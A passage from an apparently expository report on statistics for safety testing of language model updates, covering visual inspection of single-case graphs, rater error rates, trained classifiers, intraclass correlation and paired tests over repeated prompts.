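A person can do better than the rule, as Rater 1 did on both types of error. But Rater 2, who had the same credentials, missed three in five real changes under the strict standard. The two raters agreed on 87 per cent of the single series, but less often when all three verdicts had to match. Judging the series separately may have put both at a disadvantage, since someone looking at the whole graph might accept a change despite one ambiguous series. Lanovaz and Turgeon cite an earlier study in which 35 per cent of raters accepted two clear changes out of three as sufficient.

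The three-out-of-three standard lost the most power when the real change was small. For changes below three standard deviations, its power fell to 27 per cent for the rule, 60 per cent for Rater 1 and 17 per cent for Rater 2. The rise in the invented data is 2.9 baseline standard deviations, just below that threshold.

Requiring two positive comparisons out of three is therefore more sensible for a developer checking an update for harm, unless each comparison is very powerful on its own. Developers can often make each comparison more powerful by adding prompts to each run, which takes far less effort than asking a child to attend more sessions. The figures apply only roughly to an ABAB experiment, because neighbouring comparisons share a phase. If the first B phase is high by chance, it can produce both a false rise from the first A phase and a false fall to the second, so two positive comparisons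 are weaker evidence there than in two separate series.

### Waiting for stability and stopping early

All of these error rates assume that researchers fixed the length of each phase beforehand. But single-case researchers often extend the baseline until it looks stable, a practice called response-guided experimentation, which textbooks recommend. Critics have worried about its effect on false alarms since at least 1992, when Allison et al. published *Reflections on Visual Inspection, Response Guided Experimentation, and Type-I Error Rate*.

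Lanovaz and Primiani (2022), in *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs*, tested the practice directly. They generated 160,000 series whose first three or five points sloped noticeably by chance alone. From each series they built three graphs, with phase B starting immediately in the first, after the baseline had flattened in the second, and after a baseline of random length in the third. The random lengths were drawn from the same set of lengths that waiting produced. The results for the conservative dual-criteria method follow, where "autocorrelated" means a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring points.

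| Baseline | False alarms, independent points | False alarms, autocorrelated | Power, independent points | Power, autocorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and short | 3.3% | 5.7% | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| Extended until flat | 2.7% | 7.5% | 69.3% | 66.8% |
| Random length | 2.6% | 6.5% | 65.4% | 63.0% |

Waiting raised the power by almost 20 percentage points, but baselines of random length achieved most of that gain. The benefit came mainly from having a longer baseline. In a second experiment, where waiting meant continuing the baseline until its points were close together, random lengths gave slightly more power and slightly fewer false alarms than waiting did.

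The increase in false alarms was small, perhaps because the simulated researcher considered only the slope or spread of the baseline, not whether its points were high or low. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the increase would be small if a developer ended the baseline when unsafe responses happened to be low. *Single case intervention research in the health sciences* points out that setting the time of the change at random removes that choice.

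Researchers who still want to wait for stable data before making the change can hide its timing from the people who judge the graph. In masked visual analysis, which Lanovaz and Primiani describe, the change begins in one series chosen at random once every series looks stable. Raters who don't know which one was chosen then try to identify it from the data. The process repeats until the change has reached every series. With four series there are 24 possible orders, so raters who were guessing would get the whole order right about 4 per cent of the time. With three series the figure is about 17 per cent, which is too high for a correct answer to be convincing.

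Stopping phase B as soon as the graph looks convincing is more dangerous. Lanovaz and Hranchuk warn that reapplying a rule as each new point arrives may increase false alarms, and the coin-toss arithmetic gives a rough idea of the increase. Suppose the update has no effect and the developer checks the table of thresholds after every run from the fifth onwards, stopping at the first verdict of "change". The chance of a false alarm is 7 per cent by the eighth run, compared with 3.5 per cent for a single check after eight runs. It rises to 11 per cent by the twelfth run and 15 per cent by the twentieth.

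In the invented data, the first five counts after the update all fall beyond both lines, so the rule would already have indicated a change. That verdict would be legitimate if the developer had planned on five runs, but the same points are weaker evidence if the plan was to continue until a change appeared. An automated test that runs every night and alerts someone at the first "change" has this problem.

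### Checklists and trained classifiers

The dual-criteria methods don't measure immediacy directly, and they use variability only to set the size of the shift. Step-by-step protocols are meant to cover more of what a visual analyst looks for. In 2019, Wolfe, Barton and Meadan published protocols that take the analyst through a graph with yes-or-no questions. The questions make it easier to find where two people disagree, but answering each one still requires judgement. The same year, Manolov and Vannest published a rule that combines trend, variability, overlap and immediacy and requires no judgement. It produces many false alarms when phases have fewer than ten points, as they usually do in single-case research.

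A computer can also find the rule. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, here "change" and "no change". An early version learned from human verdicts on real graphs, so it could only imitate people. Lanovaz and Hranchuk instead trained theirs on 96,000 simulated graphs, half of them with a real change, so they knew the correct answer for every graph.

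In *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods*, Taylor and Lanovaz (2022) explain how the most accurate of these, a support vector classifier, classifies a graph. The program first standardises each point by subtracting the mean of the whole graph and dividing by the standard deviation. It also reverses the signs if the treatment is meant to reduce the behaviour. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each phase, and the intercept and slope of each phase's trend line. In the invented data, the standardised means are about -0.8 and +0.8, and both slopes are close to zero.

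The eight numbers represent each graph as a point in an eight-dimensional space. During training, the program looked for the boundary that left the widest margin between graphs with a change and graphs without one. Since no flat boundary separates the two groups well in eight dimensions, the program transformed the numbers into a space with more dimensions, where one does. It classifies a new graph by which side of the boundary the graph falls on. It also gives a probability, and Taylor and Lanovaz counted 0.5 or more as a change.

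In Lanovaz and Primiani's simulations, the classifier kept false alarms at about 3 per cent or less even with autocorrelated points, and its power stayed close to 70 per cent however the baseline ended. It outperformed the conservative rule only on larger changes. In the experiment on baseline trend, when the baseline was short and fixed, the classifier detected 83 per cent of changes of three standard deviations, against 54 per cent for the rule. For changes of one standard deviation, the classifier detected 18 per cent and the rule 22 per cent, so neither is adequate for detecting a small rise in dangerous behaviour. A developer who considers a missed harm worse than a false alarm could lower the classifier's cut-off from 0.5, but this would produce more false alarms.

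Taylor and Lanovaz also tried both methods on 198 real comparisons from a programme for children with feeding problems. Five expert raters agreed with one another on 84 per cent of the graphs on average, and about as often with the conservative rule (84 per cent) and the classifier (85 per cent). These figures can't show which judgements were correct, because nobody knows which of the changes were genuine. To test that, Lanovaz and Hranchuk compared raters, the rule and classifiers on 1,024 simulated graphs.

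A classifier is harder to check than a count. If the conservative rule returns "no change", the developer can see which points failed to clear which line, but the classifier's boundary can't be interpreted so simply. The classifier also depends on its training examples. Lanovaz and Hranchuk used baselines of three or five points and later phases of five or ten, with bell-shaped noise. The invented data have eight points in each phase, and counts of rare unsafe responses are lopsided and often zero. Lanovaz and Hranchuk advise testing the existing classifiers on new kinds of data before relying on them. For a language model, that means measuring the classifiers' errors on runs of the model itself.

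## How often trained people misread these graphs

Researchers proposed the conservative dual-criteria method and the classifiers to help people read graphs, so their value depends on how well people read graphs without them. Early studies measured only agreement between raters, while later ones used simulated graphs to count each rater's false alarms and misses.

### Agreement between raters

*Interrater agreement of visual analysis in single-subject decisions* (Ottenbacher, 1993) pooled 14 studies with 789 raters and found an overall agreement of 58 per cent. That is poor, since two people choosing "change" or "no change" by coin toss would agree half the time. Experienced raters agreed no more often than beginners. *Interrater agreement between visual analysts of single-case data* (Ninci, Vannest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 32 results from 19 articles and found 76 per cent agreement.

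Some trained groups judge graphs more consistently than others. In 1979 DeProspero and Cohen reported that reviewers for behavioural journals judged the same graphs inconsistently. When Kahng and colleagues repeated the study in 2010 with members of journal editorial boards, they found high agreement. *Generalized Linear Mixed Effects Modeling (GLMM) of Functional Analysis Graphical Construction Elements* (Dowdy, Prime and Peltier, 2024) describes an experiment in which instruction also improved agreement. Raters who had lines drawn on the graph agreed on 73 to 80 per cent of verdicts without training in using the lines, and on 92 to 98 per cent with it.

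High agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy, because raters can make the same mistakes. Lanovaz and Hranchuk asked five behaviour analysts with doctoral-level certification to judge the same simulated graphs. The two who agreed most often, Experts B and C, gave the same answer on 86 per cent of the graphs but were the least accurate of the five. Both were reluctant to report a change, so they tended to miss the same real changes.

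Dowdy and colleagues showed 59 certified analysts graphs of several alternating conditions and found that the analysts' verdicts seldom matched those of a published rule. But the graphs plotted random numbers, so any pattern the rule found had arisen by chance, and the mismatch can't show that the analysts were wrong.

### The experiment with an 84 per cent false alarm rate

In *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, Matyas and Greenwood (1990) asked 37 postgraduate students on a course in single-case design to judge 27 simulated AB graphs. The graphs varied in effect size, amount of random variation and autocorrelation (0, 0.3 or 0.6). Depending on the type of graph, the students reported a change in 16 to 84 per cent of cases where there was none, and missed 0 to 22 per cent of the real changes. These results contradict the assumption, in Baer's defence of visual analysis, that people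 seldom see changes that aren't there.

The highest figure came from a single graph, because the experiment had only one graph for each combination of conditions. Fisher, Kelley and Lomas later applied a common statistical model to that graph, and the result also indicated a change. Perhaps the students read the graph correctly and chance had produced what looked like an effect.

The simulation also had a flaw, which three psychologists pointed out in 2021. When there was no effect, Matyas and Greenwood generated each point from the one before it with the formula

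y(t) = a × y(t−1) + b + e(t)

where a is the autocorrelation, b is a constant and e(t) is random error. Judging from the published graphs, b was about 20. The first point has no predecessor, so its expected value is 20. With an autocorrelation of 0.3, the second is 0.3 × 20 + 20 = 26, the third is 27.8, and later points level off near 28.6. The baseline therefore starts low and climbs, which leaves its average about 1.2 below that of the second phase. With an autocorrelation of 0.6 the gap is about 7.4. A student who reported a change in one of these graphs was partly right, yet the experiment counted the answer as a false alarm.

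### A corrected version

The three psychologists corrected the formula so that each point carried over only the previous point's random deviation, not its whole value. They also used 20 graphs for each condition instead of one. Each graph had ten points before the change and ten after. Half contained a real effect of one standard deviation, and half had an autocorrelation of 0.3.

Fifty adults recruited online judged the graphs, which were presented as records of a kindergarten pupil's aggression before and after a move to another classroom. They first practised on 40 graphs and learned the right answer after each one. Then they judged 80 more without feedback and bet points worth real money on every verdict. The bets were used to distinguish guesses from confident mistakes.

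The table gives the false alarm rates at each level of confidence. Its last column gives the rates calculated for people who simply compare the averages of the two phases and report any gap above a fixed size. An autocorrelation of 0.3 makes chance gaps about 36 per cent larger in graphs of this length, because one unusually high point pulls up the next few.

| Answers counted as "change" | No autocorrelation | Autocorrelation of 0.3 | Predicted from comparing averages |
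|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, probably or definitely | 33% | 49% | 47% |
| Probably or definitely | 20% | 34% | 34% |
| Definitely | 9% | 20% | 21% |

The prediction fits closely, although other rules of thumb could produce similar figures. Autocorrelation made people report more changes that weren't there but did not affect how often they found real ones.

A second experiment used 46 graduate students, mostly in behaviour analysis. Nearly all had taken a course that emphasised single-subject designs, and most had used such designs in their own work. Their results were almost identical to those of the online volunteers. Before starting, they expected to get 80 per cent of the graphs right, but they got 69 per cent. By the end, they slightly underestimated their score, at 65 per cent.

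A statistical test built for short, autocorrelated series did better on the same graphs. It gave false alarms on 2 of the 20 no-change graphs with autocorrelation and 2 of the 20 without. Many common tests would do worse because they assume the data points are independent.

Real graphs show a similar pattern, though it is harder to interpret. In *Comparing Visual and Statistical Analysis in Single-Case Studies Using Published Studies*, Harrington and Velicer reanalysed graphs that the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* published in 2010. Where the original researchers' conclusions differed from the statistical results, the data were usually autocorrelated, and the researchers had often seen an effect that the analysis did not confirm. Nobody knows which of those effects were real, so either method could be wrong.

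### Five experts and 1,024 graphs

Lanovaz and Hranchuk's raters all taught in programmes that train behaviour analysts. They had a month to decide whether each of 1,024 simulated AB graphs showed an increase that would be convincing if the researcher reversed and repeated it. The real effects ranged from one to five standard deviations.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expert A | 74% |
| Expert B | 63% |
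| Expert C | 63% |
| Expert D | 74% |
| Expert E | 70% |
| Conservative dual-criteria method | 73% |
| Support vector classifier | 81% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 1,024 graphs, 640 contained a real change, so someone who answered "change" every time would have scored 62.5 per cent, practically the same as Experts B and C did.

Experts with equal accuracy can also make very different errors. Expert A reported a change in more than 40 per cent of the graphs without one, but was still 74 per cent accurate, so must have caught more than 80 per cent of the real changes. Expert C had the fewest false alarms of the five and the lowest power. C's accuracy of 63 per cent would imply a power of about 41 per cent if C gave no false alarms, and only slightly more if C gave a few.

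A developer who asks one colleague to judge the invented data needs to know how accurate that colleague is. If one update in five really makes a model less safe, a verdict of "change" from a rater with a false alarm rate of 40 per cent and a power of 82 per cent would be right only about a third of the time. From a rater with the 5 per cent and 89 per cent that the better of Lanovaz and Turgeon's two professors achieved on single series, it would be right about four times in five.

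Both professors gave few false alarms, probably in large part because their graphs had no added trend. Lanovaz and Hranchuk tilted half of theirs by 30 degrees, which added a rise of 0.58 standard deviations from each point to the next. The tilt alone separates the baseline and later averages by 2.3 standard deviations in a graph with three baseline points and five later ones, and by 4.3 in a graph with five and ten. Raters have to discount this difference by eye, and all of them gave more false alarms on the tilted graphs. The rule and the classifiers did too, although the classifiers and Experts B and C were less affected.

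Unexpectedly, three of the five experts and the conservative rule gave more false alarms when the second phase had ten points than when it had five, possibly because a longer phase gives a trend more time to carry the points away from the baseline. A model with fixed weights should rarely produce such a trend, so its graphs should be easier to read than half of those in the experiment.

### Why autocorrelation misled one group and not the other

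Lanovaz and Hranchuk also varied autocorrelation and found no significant effect on anyone's false alarm rate. This seems to contradict the 2021 experiments, but the two studies differed greatly in how much autocorrelation could raise that rate.

Autocorrelation was weaker in Lanovaz and Hranchuk's graphs than in the 2021 graphs, at 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the phases were mostly shorter. In a short phase, each chance deviation affects fewer later points. Together, these differences meant that autocorrelation widened the chance gaps between phase averages by 14 to 19 per cent in their graphs, depending on the phase lengths, compared with 36 per cent in the 2021 graphs.

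If a rater compares averages and has a 20 per cent false alarm rate on independent points, a widening of 16 per cent would raise that rate to only about 23 per cent. Lanovaz and Hranchuk had 192 no-change graphs with autocorrelation and 192 without, so the margin of error around a rate of 20 per cent in each group is nearly six percentage points either way. Their study would probably have missed such a small rise. Its result is compatible with the 2021 finding and doesn't show that weak autocorrelation is harmless.

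Stronger autocorrelation is common. A survey of studies published in 2008 found an average autocorrelation of 0.20 across single-case designs, but 0.75 in simple designs with one long phase after another. In alternating designs, where the condition can change at every session, the average was about zero. The AB design already does little to rule out outside events as the cause of a change, and it also tends to produce the kind of autocorrelation that misleads people who judge graphs by eye.

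*Measuring the Accuracy of Hierarchal Linear Models and Visual Analysis* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, compared 18 certified analysts with hierarchical linear models, which are statistical models that account for the grouping of sessions within phases. The graphs followed an ABA design, which ends with a return to baseline. Overall, the statistical models made fewer errors than the analysts, especially when the data had autocorrelation or a trend. They did no better when the analysts saw only a single graph. Their advantage appeared when the task was to judge sets of four or sixteen graphs together, which is a different problem from deciding whether one AI model has changed.

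### How the drawing changes the verdict

Raters can reach different conclusions from the same data depending on how the graph is drawn. Dowdy and colleagues describe an experiment by Dart and Radley, who showed analysts ABAB graphs of a behaviour measured in percentages. The false alarm rate was 4.7 per cent when the vertical axis went up to 80 per cent, but 21.9 per cent when it stopped at 40 per cent, which made the same fluctuations look larger.

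Lanovaz and Hranchuk found something similar when they added a constant to every point, which has the same effect as changing the scale. When the fluctuations looked larger relative to the overall height of the data, three of their five experts gave more false alarms and all five detected more of the real changes. The results from the rule and the classifiers stayed the same, because adding a constant doesn't alter the differences between points.

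Showing the whole possible range, as is usually advised, can hide a change in rare behaviour. On an axis from 0 to 100, the rise in the invented data from 11.5 to 16.25 unsafe responses would take up less than 5 per cent of the height, and most readers would see two nearly flat lines. On an axis from 8 to 20, it would take up 40 per cent. Both graphs are accurate, but a developer who chooses the axis after seeing the counts can make the update look harmless or alarming. It is better to use one fixed scale for every graph of the same test.

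Radley and colleagues also studied the graph's proportions. They divided the length of the horizontal axis by the height of the vertical axis, then by the number of points that fit along the horizontal axis. Analysts gave more false alarms when the result was below 0.14. The invented data have sixteen points, so a graph 1.5 times as wide as it is tall scores 0.09. To reach 0.14, it would have to be about 2.2 times as wide as it is tall. Very few published graphs follow recommendations of this kind.

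*The effect of the level of data presentation on visual analysts' decisions* (2024) tested 11 analysts on graphs of identical data that combined different numbers of measurements into each point, as when someone plots weekly averages instead of daily ones. The analysts judged the effect to be larger when each point combined more measurements.

In the invented data, averaging the runs in pairs gives 11, 12.5, 11 and 11.5 before the update, and 16, 16, 15.5 and 17.5 after it. The rise is still 4.75, but the typical spread within a phase falls from 1.64 to 0.79, so the same responses now give a rise of 6.0 standard deviations instead of 2.9. A developer should therefore decide in advance how many prompts and passes to combine into each point, and should not compare graphs whose points combine different amounts of data.

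Labels and background information can also influence a rater. Ninci and colleagues examined them as a possible reason why agreement varies between studies. *An exploration of the interrater agreement of visual analysis* (Ford, Rudolph and colleagues, 2020) compared ratings with and without such context, and Lanovaz and Hranchuk count it among the studies with high agreement. Taylor and Lanovaz removed the behaviour's name, the phase labels and the vertical-axis values from their clinical graphs. Their raters still reached 84 per cent agreement (an average kappa of 0.66), close to the 83 per cent that 52 experts reached on published graphs in an earlier study. The two sets of graphs differ in other ways, but the similar figures suggest that raters can agree reasonably well without this information.

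Background knowledge can bias a rater's verdict. Someone who has heard that an update caused trouble may see trouble in the graph, and the engineer who built the update may see none. To reduce this bias, the developer can give the rater an unlabelled graph, mixed in with graphs of other tests where nothing changed. Masked visual analysis also hides when the change began.

### Language models as readers

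A company that tests many behaviours after every update may want to have a language model read the graphs. *AI-Based Evaluation of Intervention Effects in Single-Case Designs* (2026), presented at a conference in April, tested Claude, Anthropic's model, on 80 simulated AB graphs. Claude identified the phase lengths and trends with at least 85 per cent accuracy. It detected 93 per cent of the real effects, but it also reported an effect in 33 per cent of the graphs that had none. It did worse on graphs with a trend or high variability, as one would expect from the human results.

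Eighty graphs give only a rough estimate. If half of them showed no real effect, the false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 20 to 48 per cent. Newer models may also do better. Still, a reader with a 33 per cent false alarm rate who checked 60 behaviours after an update that changed nothing would report about 20 of them as changed. After a few such reports, the developer's staff would probably start ignoring them.

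A developer has little reason to use a language model to read these graphs. Researchers who combine published studies often have only the printed graphs, and *Exploring Large Language Models for Graphical Data Extraction in Single Case Design* (2026) tests whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can recover the numbers for them. A developer already has the numbers, and a short program can apply a fixed rule to them exactly. The program will give the same result every time, whereas a language model may not.

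### The defence of visual analysis

Defenders of visual analysis can fairly object that many of these experiments were harder than the work analysts normally do. The 2021 experiments used real effects of only one standard deviation, while Lanovaz and Hranchuk note that most single-case studies that demonstrate an effect find one larger than three standard deviations. People do well with changes of that size. In Lanovaz and Turgeon's graphs with changes above three standard deviations, the better professor found the change in all three series every time, and the weaker one found it in at least two of the three 97 per cent of the time.

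However, published effects are typically large partly because journals prefer clear results. Their size is also a poor guide to the effects of updating a language model, which may change a behaviour slightly or not at all. Many changes a developer would want to know about will be smaller than three standard deviations.

Another objection is that nobody should draw a firm conclusion from a single AB graph. When Lanovaz and Turgeon required a change in at least two of three series, the professors' false alarm rates fell to 1 per cent and zero.

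How much this protects a developer depends on the rater. The table shows the results if errors in the three comparisons are independent.

| False alarm rate on one comparison | At least 2 of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 35% | 6.4% |

Repeating the comparison nearly eliminates false alarms for a careful rater. For someone like Expert A, requiring two out of three comparisons to show a change barely lowers the false alarm rate. Requiring all three still leaves the rate above 5 per cent and somewhat reduces statistical power.

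Simulated graphs may not resemble real ones, so Lanovaz (2026), in *Machine Learning to Analyze Single-Case Graphs*, used nearly 17,000 graphs of real data from an existing collection, in which nothing had changed. Lanovaz, Huxley and Dufour (2017), in *Using the dual‐criteria methods to supplement visual inspection*, had earlier assembled 16,927 data sets from published studies to look for false alarms. In the 2026 study, the support vector classifier again gave fewer false alarms on average than the dual-criteria methods. Larger differences between the phase averages, less variability and downward trends all made false alarms more likely. The study supports the classifier, but no people judged the graphs, so it doesn't measure how accurate human raters are on real data.

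Raters differ widely, so training could help. Fronte (2026), in *Assessing Visual Analysis Skills with Board Certified Behavior Analysts*, tested 16 certified analysts on the decisions they would make from graphs. Only four reached the required standard unaided, and the other twelve all made more correct decisions once they had a flowchart. Lanovaz and Hranchuk suggest having analysts practise on simulated graphs with known answers until their errors on new ones are acceptably low. They estimate that 300 graphs with a real change would be enough to measure a rater's power to within about five percentage points if it were near 80 per cent. A developer could use the same exercise to judge how far to trust a particular colleague.

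## How repeated runs of one model depend on each other

A developer who doesn't trust visual inspection can use a significance test instead, but most common tests assume that observations are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Repeated runs of a language model violate this assumption in several ways.

The invented data contain 92 unsafe responses out of 800 before the update (11.5 per cent) and 130 out of 800 after it (16.25 per cent). If the developer treats all 1,600 responses as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a difference due to chance alone) is 1.73 percentage points. Dividing the observed difference of 4.75 points by the standard error gives z = 2.7, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.006). But the 1,600 responses came from only 100 prompts, and responses to the same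 prompt tend to be alike.

### The same prompts, repeated

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that start the random draw of words). Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, the lowest setting, 5 to 12 per cent received different labels across the five seeds. Some changes were only between neighbouring labels, so a simple safe-or-unsafe score would change less often.

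Larsen presents these figures as evidence of instability, and they do show that one response per prompt is unreliable. They also mean that 72 to 82 per cent of the prompts got the same label all 20 times, so for those prompts the second response added almost nothing to the first. The instability was concentrated in a few kinds of request. In Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of the copyright prompts were unstable by Larsen's definition (fewer than 16 of 20 labels agreed), but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were.

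The intraclass correlation measures how strongly responses cluster by prompt. It is the share of the variation that comes from differences between prompts rather than between repeats of the same prompt, and it equals the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose 83 of 100 prompts always get a safe response, 6 always get an unsafe one, and 11 get an unsafe one half the time. The average is 11.5 unsafe responses per run, as in phase A, and the intraclass correlation is 0.73. If all 100 prompts had the same 11.5 per cent chance of an unsafe response, the intraclass correlation would be zero.

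Researchers have found high intraclass correlations on several kinds of task. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge, ten times per item, whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When Zhang and Martinez fitted a statistical model that treated the judgements as independent, its 95 per cent intervals for how often the judges accepted wrong answers missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings.

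The clustering is even stronger at temperature zero. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of twenty models using 225 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. Most models answered each scenario 30 times, giving 6,750 responses per model. The median intraclass correlation was 0.985, so Didenko and colleagues treated the 6,750 responses as 225 observations. Treating every response as independent would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

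Agents are less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found intraclass correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on tasks that require several steps and tools. The lowest came from GPT-4o with web search on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time. None of these three studies measured safety, so a developer should calculate the intraclass correlation for their own safety test instead of using a published value.

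### The design effect

The intraclass correlation determines how much information repeats add. Take m responses to one prompt, each with variance v, where any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is mv from the individual responses plus m(m − 1)ρv from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(v/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the responses were independent, the variance would be v/m. The part in square brackets is therefore the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and need it when they interview several people from the same household or street.

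A developer would normally calculate ρ, the intraclass correlation, from the record of each prompt, but the invented run totals are enough for a rough estimate. If every prompt had the same 11.5 per cent chance of an unsafe response, the phase A totals would have a variance of 100 × 0.115 × 0.885 = 10.2. Their actual variance is 2.6, about a quarter of that. The other three quarters comes from differences between prompts, which cannot make the totals vary because every run uses the same prompts. ρ is therefore about 0.75. The same calculation for phase B gives 0.80.

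With eight repeats and a correlation of 0.75, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.75 = 6.25, so the 800 responses in each phase carry as much information as 800/6.25 = 128 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √6.25 = 2.5, from 1.73 to 4.3 percentage points. This lowers z from 2.7 to 1.1, with a p-value of 0.27, so the rise is no longer significant.

Running each prompt more times would hardly help. As m grows, the information from one prompt's responses approaches that of 1/ρ independent responses, or 1.33 here, so 100 prompts can never provide more information than 133 independent responses. Adding prompts helps far more. The table shows how many independent responses 800 responses per phase would be equivalent to if the developer divided them differently between prompts and runs, assuming the same percentages and the same correlation.

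| Prompts | Repeats of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 800 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 2 | 1.75 | 457 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 4 | 3.25 | 246 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 6.25 | 128 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 16 | 12.25 | 65 | 0.8 |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In their example, spreading 400 responses over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68 per cent. However, they also recommend a confidence interval based on the total number of responses, which would be right only if repeats of the same task were independent.

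Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts whose results are unstable, and a visual analyst needs them to judge run-to-run variation.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

The test that gave z = 1.1 wrongly allows for chance differences in prompt difficulty between the phases, which cannot occur when both phases use the same 100 prompts. A paired test removes this source of error by comparing each prompt's results in one phase with its results in the other.

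For each prompt, the developer counts the unsafe responses in phase A and in phase B and takes the difference. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by the square root of 100. Evan Miller gave this formula for language model evaluations in 2024, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends it to more than two models.

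Unsafe responses rose by 38, from 92 to 130, but the result of the paired test depends on how that rise was spread across prompts. Suppose four prompts went from never unsafe to always unsafe, a fifth went from never unsafe to unsafe in six of its eight runs, and the other 95 kept their counts. The average difference is 0.38 responses per prompt and the standard deviation is 1.67, so t = 0.38/0.167 = 2.3, with a p-value of 0.025. (A t-value is like a z-value, but allows for the spread being estimated from the data.) If 38 prompts each gained one unsafe response instead, the standard deviation is 0.49 and t is 7.8.

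These are the two extremes if no prompt became safer. Repeated runs would vary too much to produce the second pattern exactly, so 7.8 is the upper limit and an unlikely result. If some prompts became safer, t could be lower than 2.3. For example, if about fourteen prompts turned unsafe and nine turned safe, the total could still rise by 38, but t would be only about 1.0. All three cases would have the same run totals.

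Ignoring the pairing also reduces statistical power on real data. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on the same 1,497 exam questions. The F statistic, which measures how clearly the models differ, was 2.90 when the analysis ignored which question each score came from and 4.45 when it matched the scores by question.

The errors from ignoring clustering and ignoring pairing can also cancel out. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave 200 harmful prompts eight times each to VibeThinker-3B, a small open model, and to a version with extra safety training. The training reduced the unsafe rate from 15.4 to 9.9 per cent. They estimated the uncertainty by drawing 200 prompts at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping all the responses to a prompt together, and recalculating the difference. Over 5,000 draws, the middle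 95 per cent of the differences ran from 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Pooling all 3,200 responses as if they were independent would give almost the same interval, 3.2 to 7.8. But a developer can't count on the errors cancelling, and the correct method requires no extra data. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes a free Python library that can resample whole clusters.

### These 100 prompts, or prompts like them

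The developer could also ignore individual prompts and compare the eight run totals in phase A with the eight in phase B. The totals have a standard deviation of 1.64 within a phase, so the standard error of the difference is 0.82 unsafe responses per run. The result is t = 4.75/0.82 = 5.8, with a p-value of about 0.00005.

| Analysis of the invented data | Standard error, in percentage points | Result | p-value |
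|---|---|---|---|
| All responses pooled as independent | 1.7 | z = 2.7 | 0.006 |
| Clustered by prompt, unpaired | 4.3 | z = 1.1 | 0.27 |
| Run totals | 0.8 | t = 5.8 | 0.00005 |
| Paired by prompt, rise confined to five prompts | 2.1 | t = 2.3 | 0.025 |
| Paired by prompt, rise spread over 38 prompts | 0.6 | t = 7.8 | below 0.00001 |

The pooled test is wrong because its assumption is false. The others differ partly because they test different things. The analysis of run totals treats the 100 prompts as fixed and tests whether the model now responds to them less safely. Its standard error includes only the random variation between runs, so it would shrink towards zero with enough runs. With 100 runs per phase it would be 0.23 points, but the developer would have learned nothing about any other prompt.

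The clustered and paired tests treat the 100 prompts as a sample and are used to judge whether the model has become less safe on prompts of that kind. If the rise is confined to five prompts, the developer can be nearly certain that the model now fails on those five. But a different 100 prompts might have included only one such prompt, or ten, and the paired test has to allow for that variation.

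Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a wider population of similar questions. Which one to estimate depends on what the prompts represent. The developer can compare run totals if the 100 prompts are the complete list of requests it has promised its model will refuse, but it needs the paired test if they stand for all the harmful requests that users might type.

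Even the paired test assumes that the prompts resemble a random sample of the requests that matter, but testers often pick prompts because an earlier model failed on them. Results from such a set apply to other prompts chosen the same way, and may poorly predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

Published evaluations often report margins of error that reflect only repeated attempts at the same tasks, without making that clear. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists several benchmarks that do this and advises readers to treat their margins as lower bounds. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents, the published margins separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but none were separated once Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and for differences between the programs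 that run the agents.

A graph of run totals has the same limitation. Each point is a total over the same 100 prompts, so the gap between the phases, the lack of overlap and the stability of the baseline all describe only those prompts. An analyst who sees two clearly separated phases is right that something changed, but may wrongly assume that the change extends to other prompts. Adding runs makes the graph more convincing but provides no further support for that assumption.

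### Paraphrases of one prompt

Test designers often enlarge a set of prompts by rewording each request several times. The rewordings share a subject, so the model's responses to them are likely to be correlated, though usually less than its responses to exact repeats. If they are correlated, the independent unit is the request, not the individual prompt.

This can change the test result on the invented data. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and the five prompts that became unsafe are all wordings of the same request. Then only one request out of 20 has changed. A paired test on the 20 requests gives t = 1.0, while the test that counts every wording separately gives t = 2.3.

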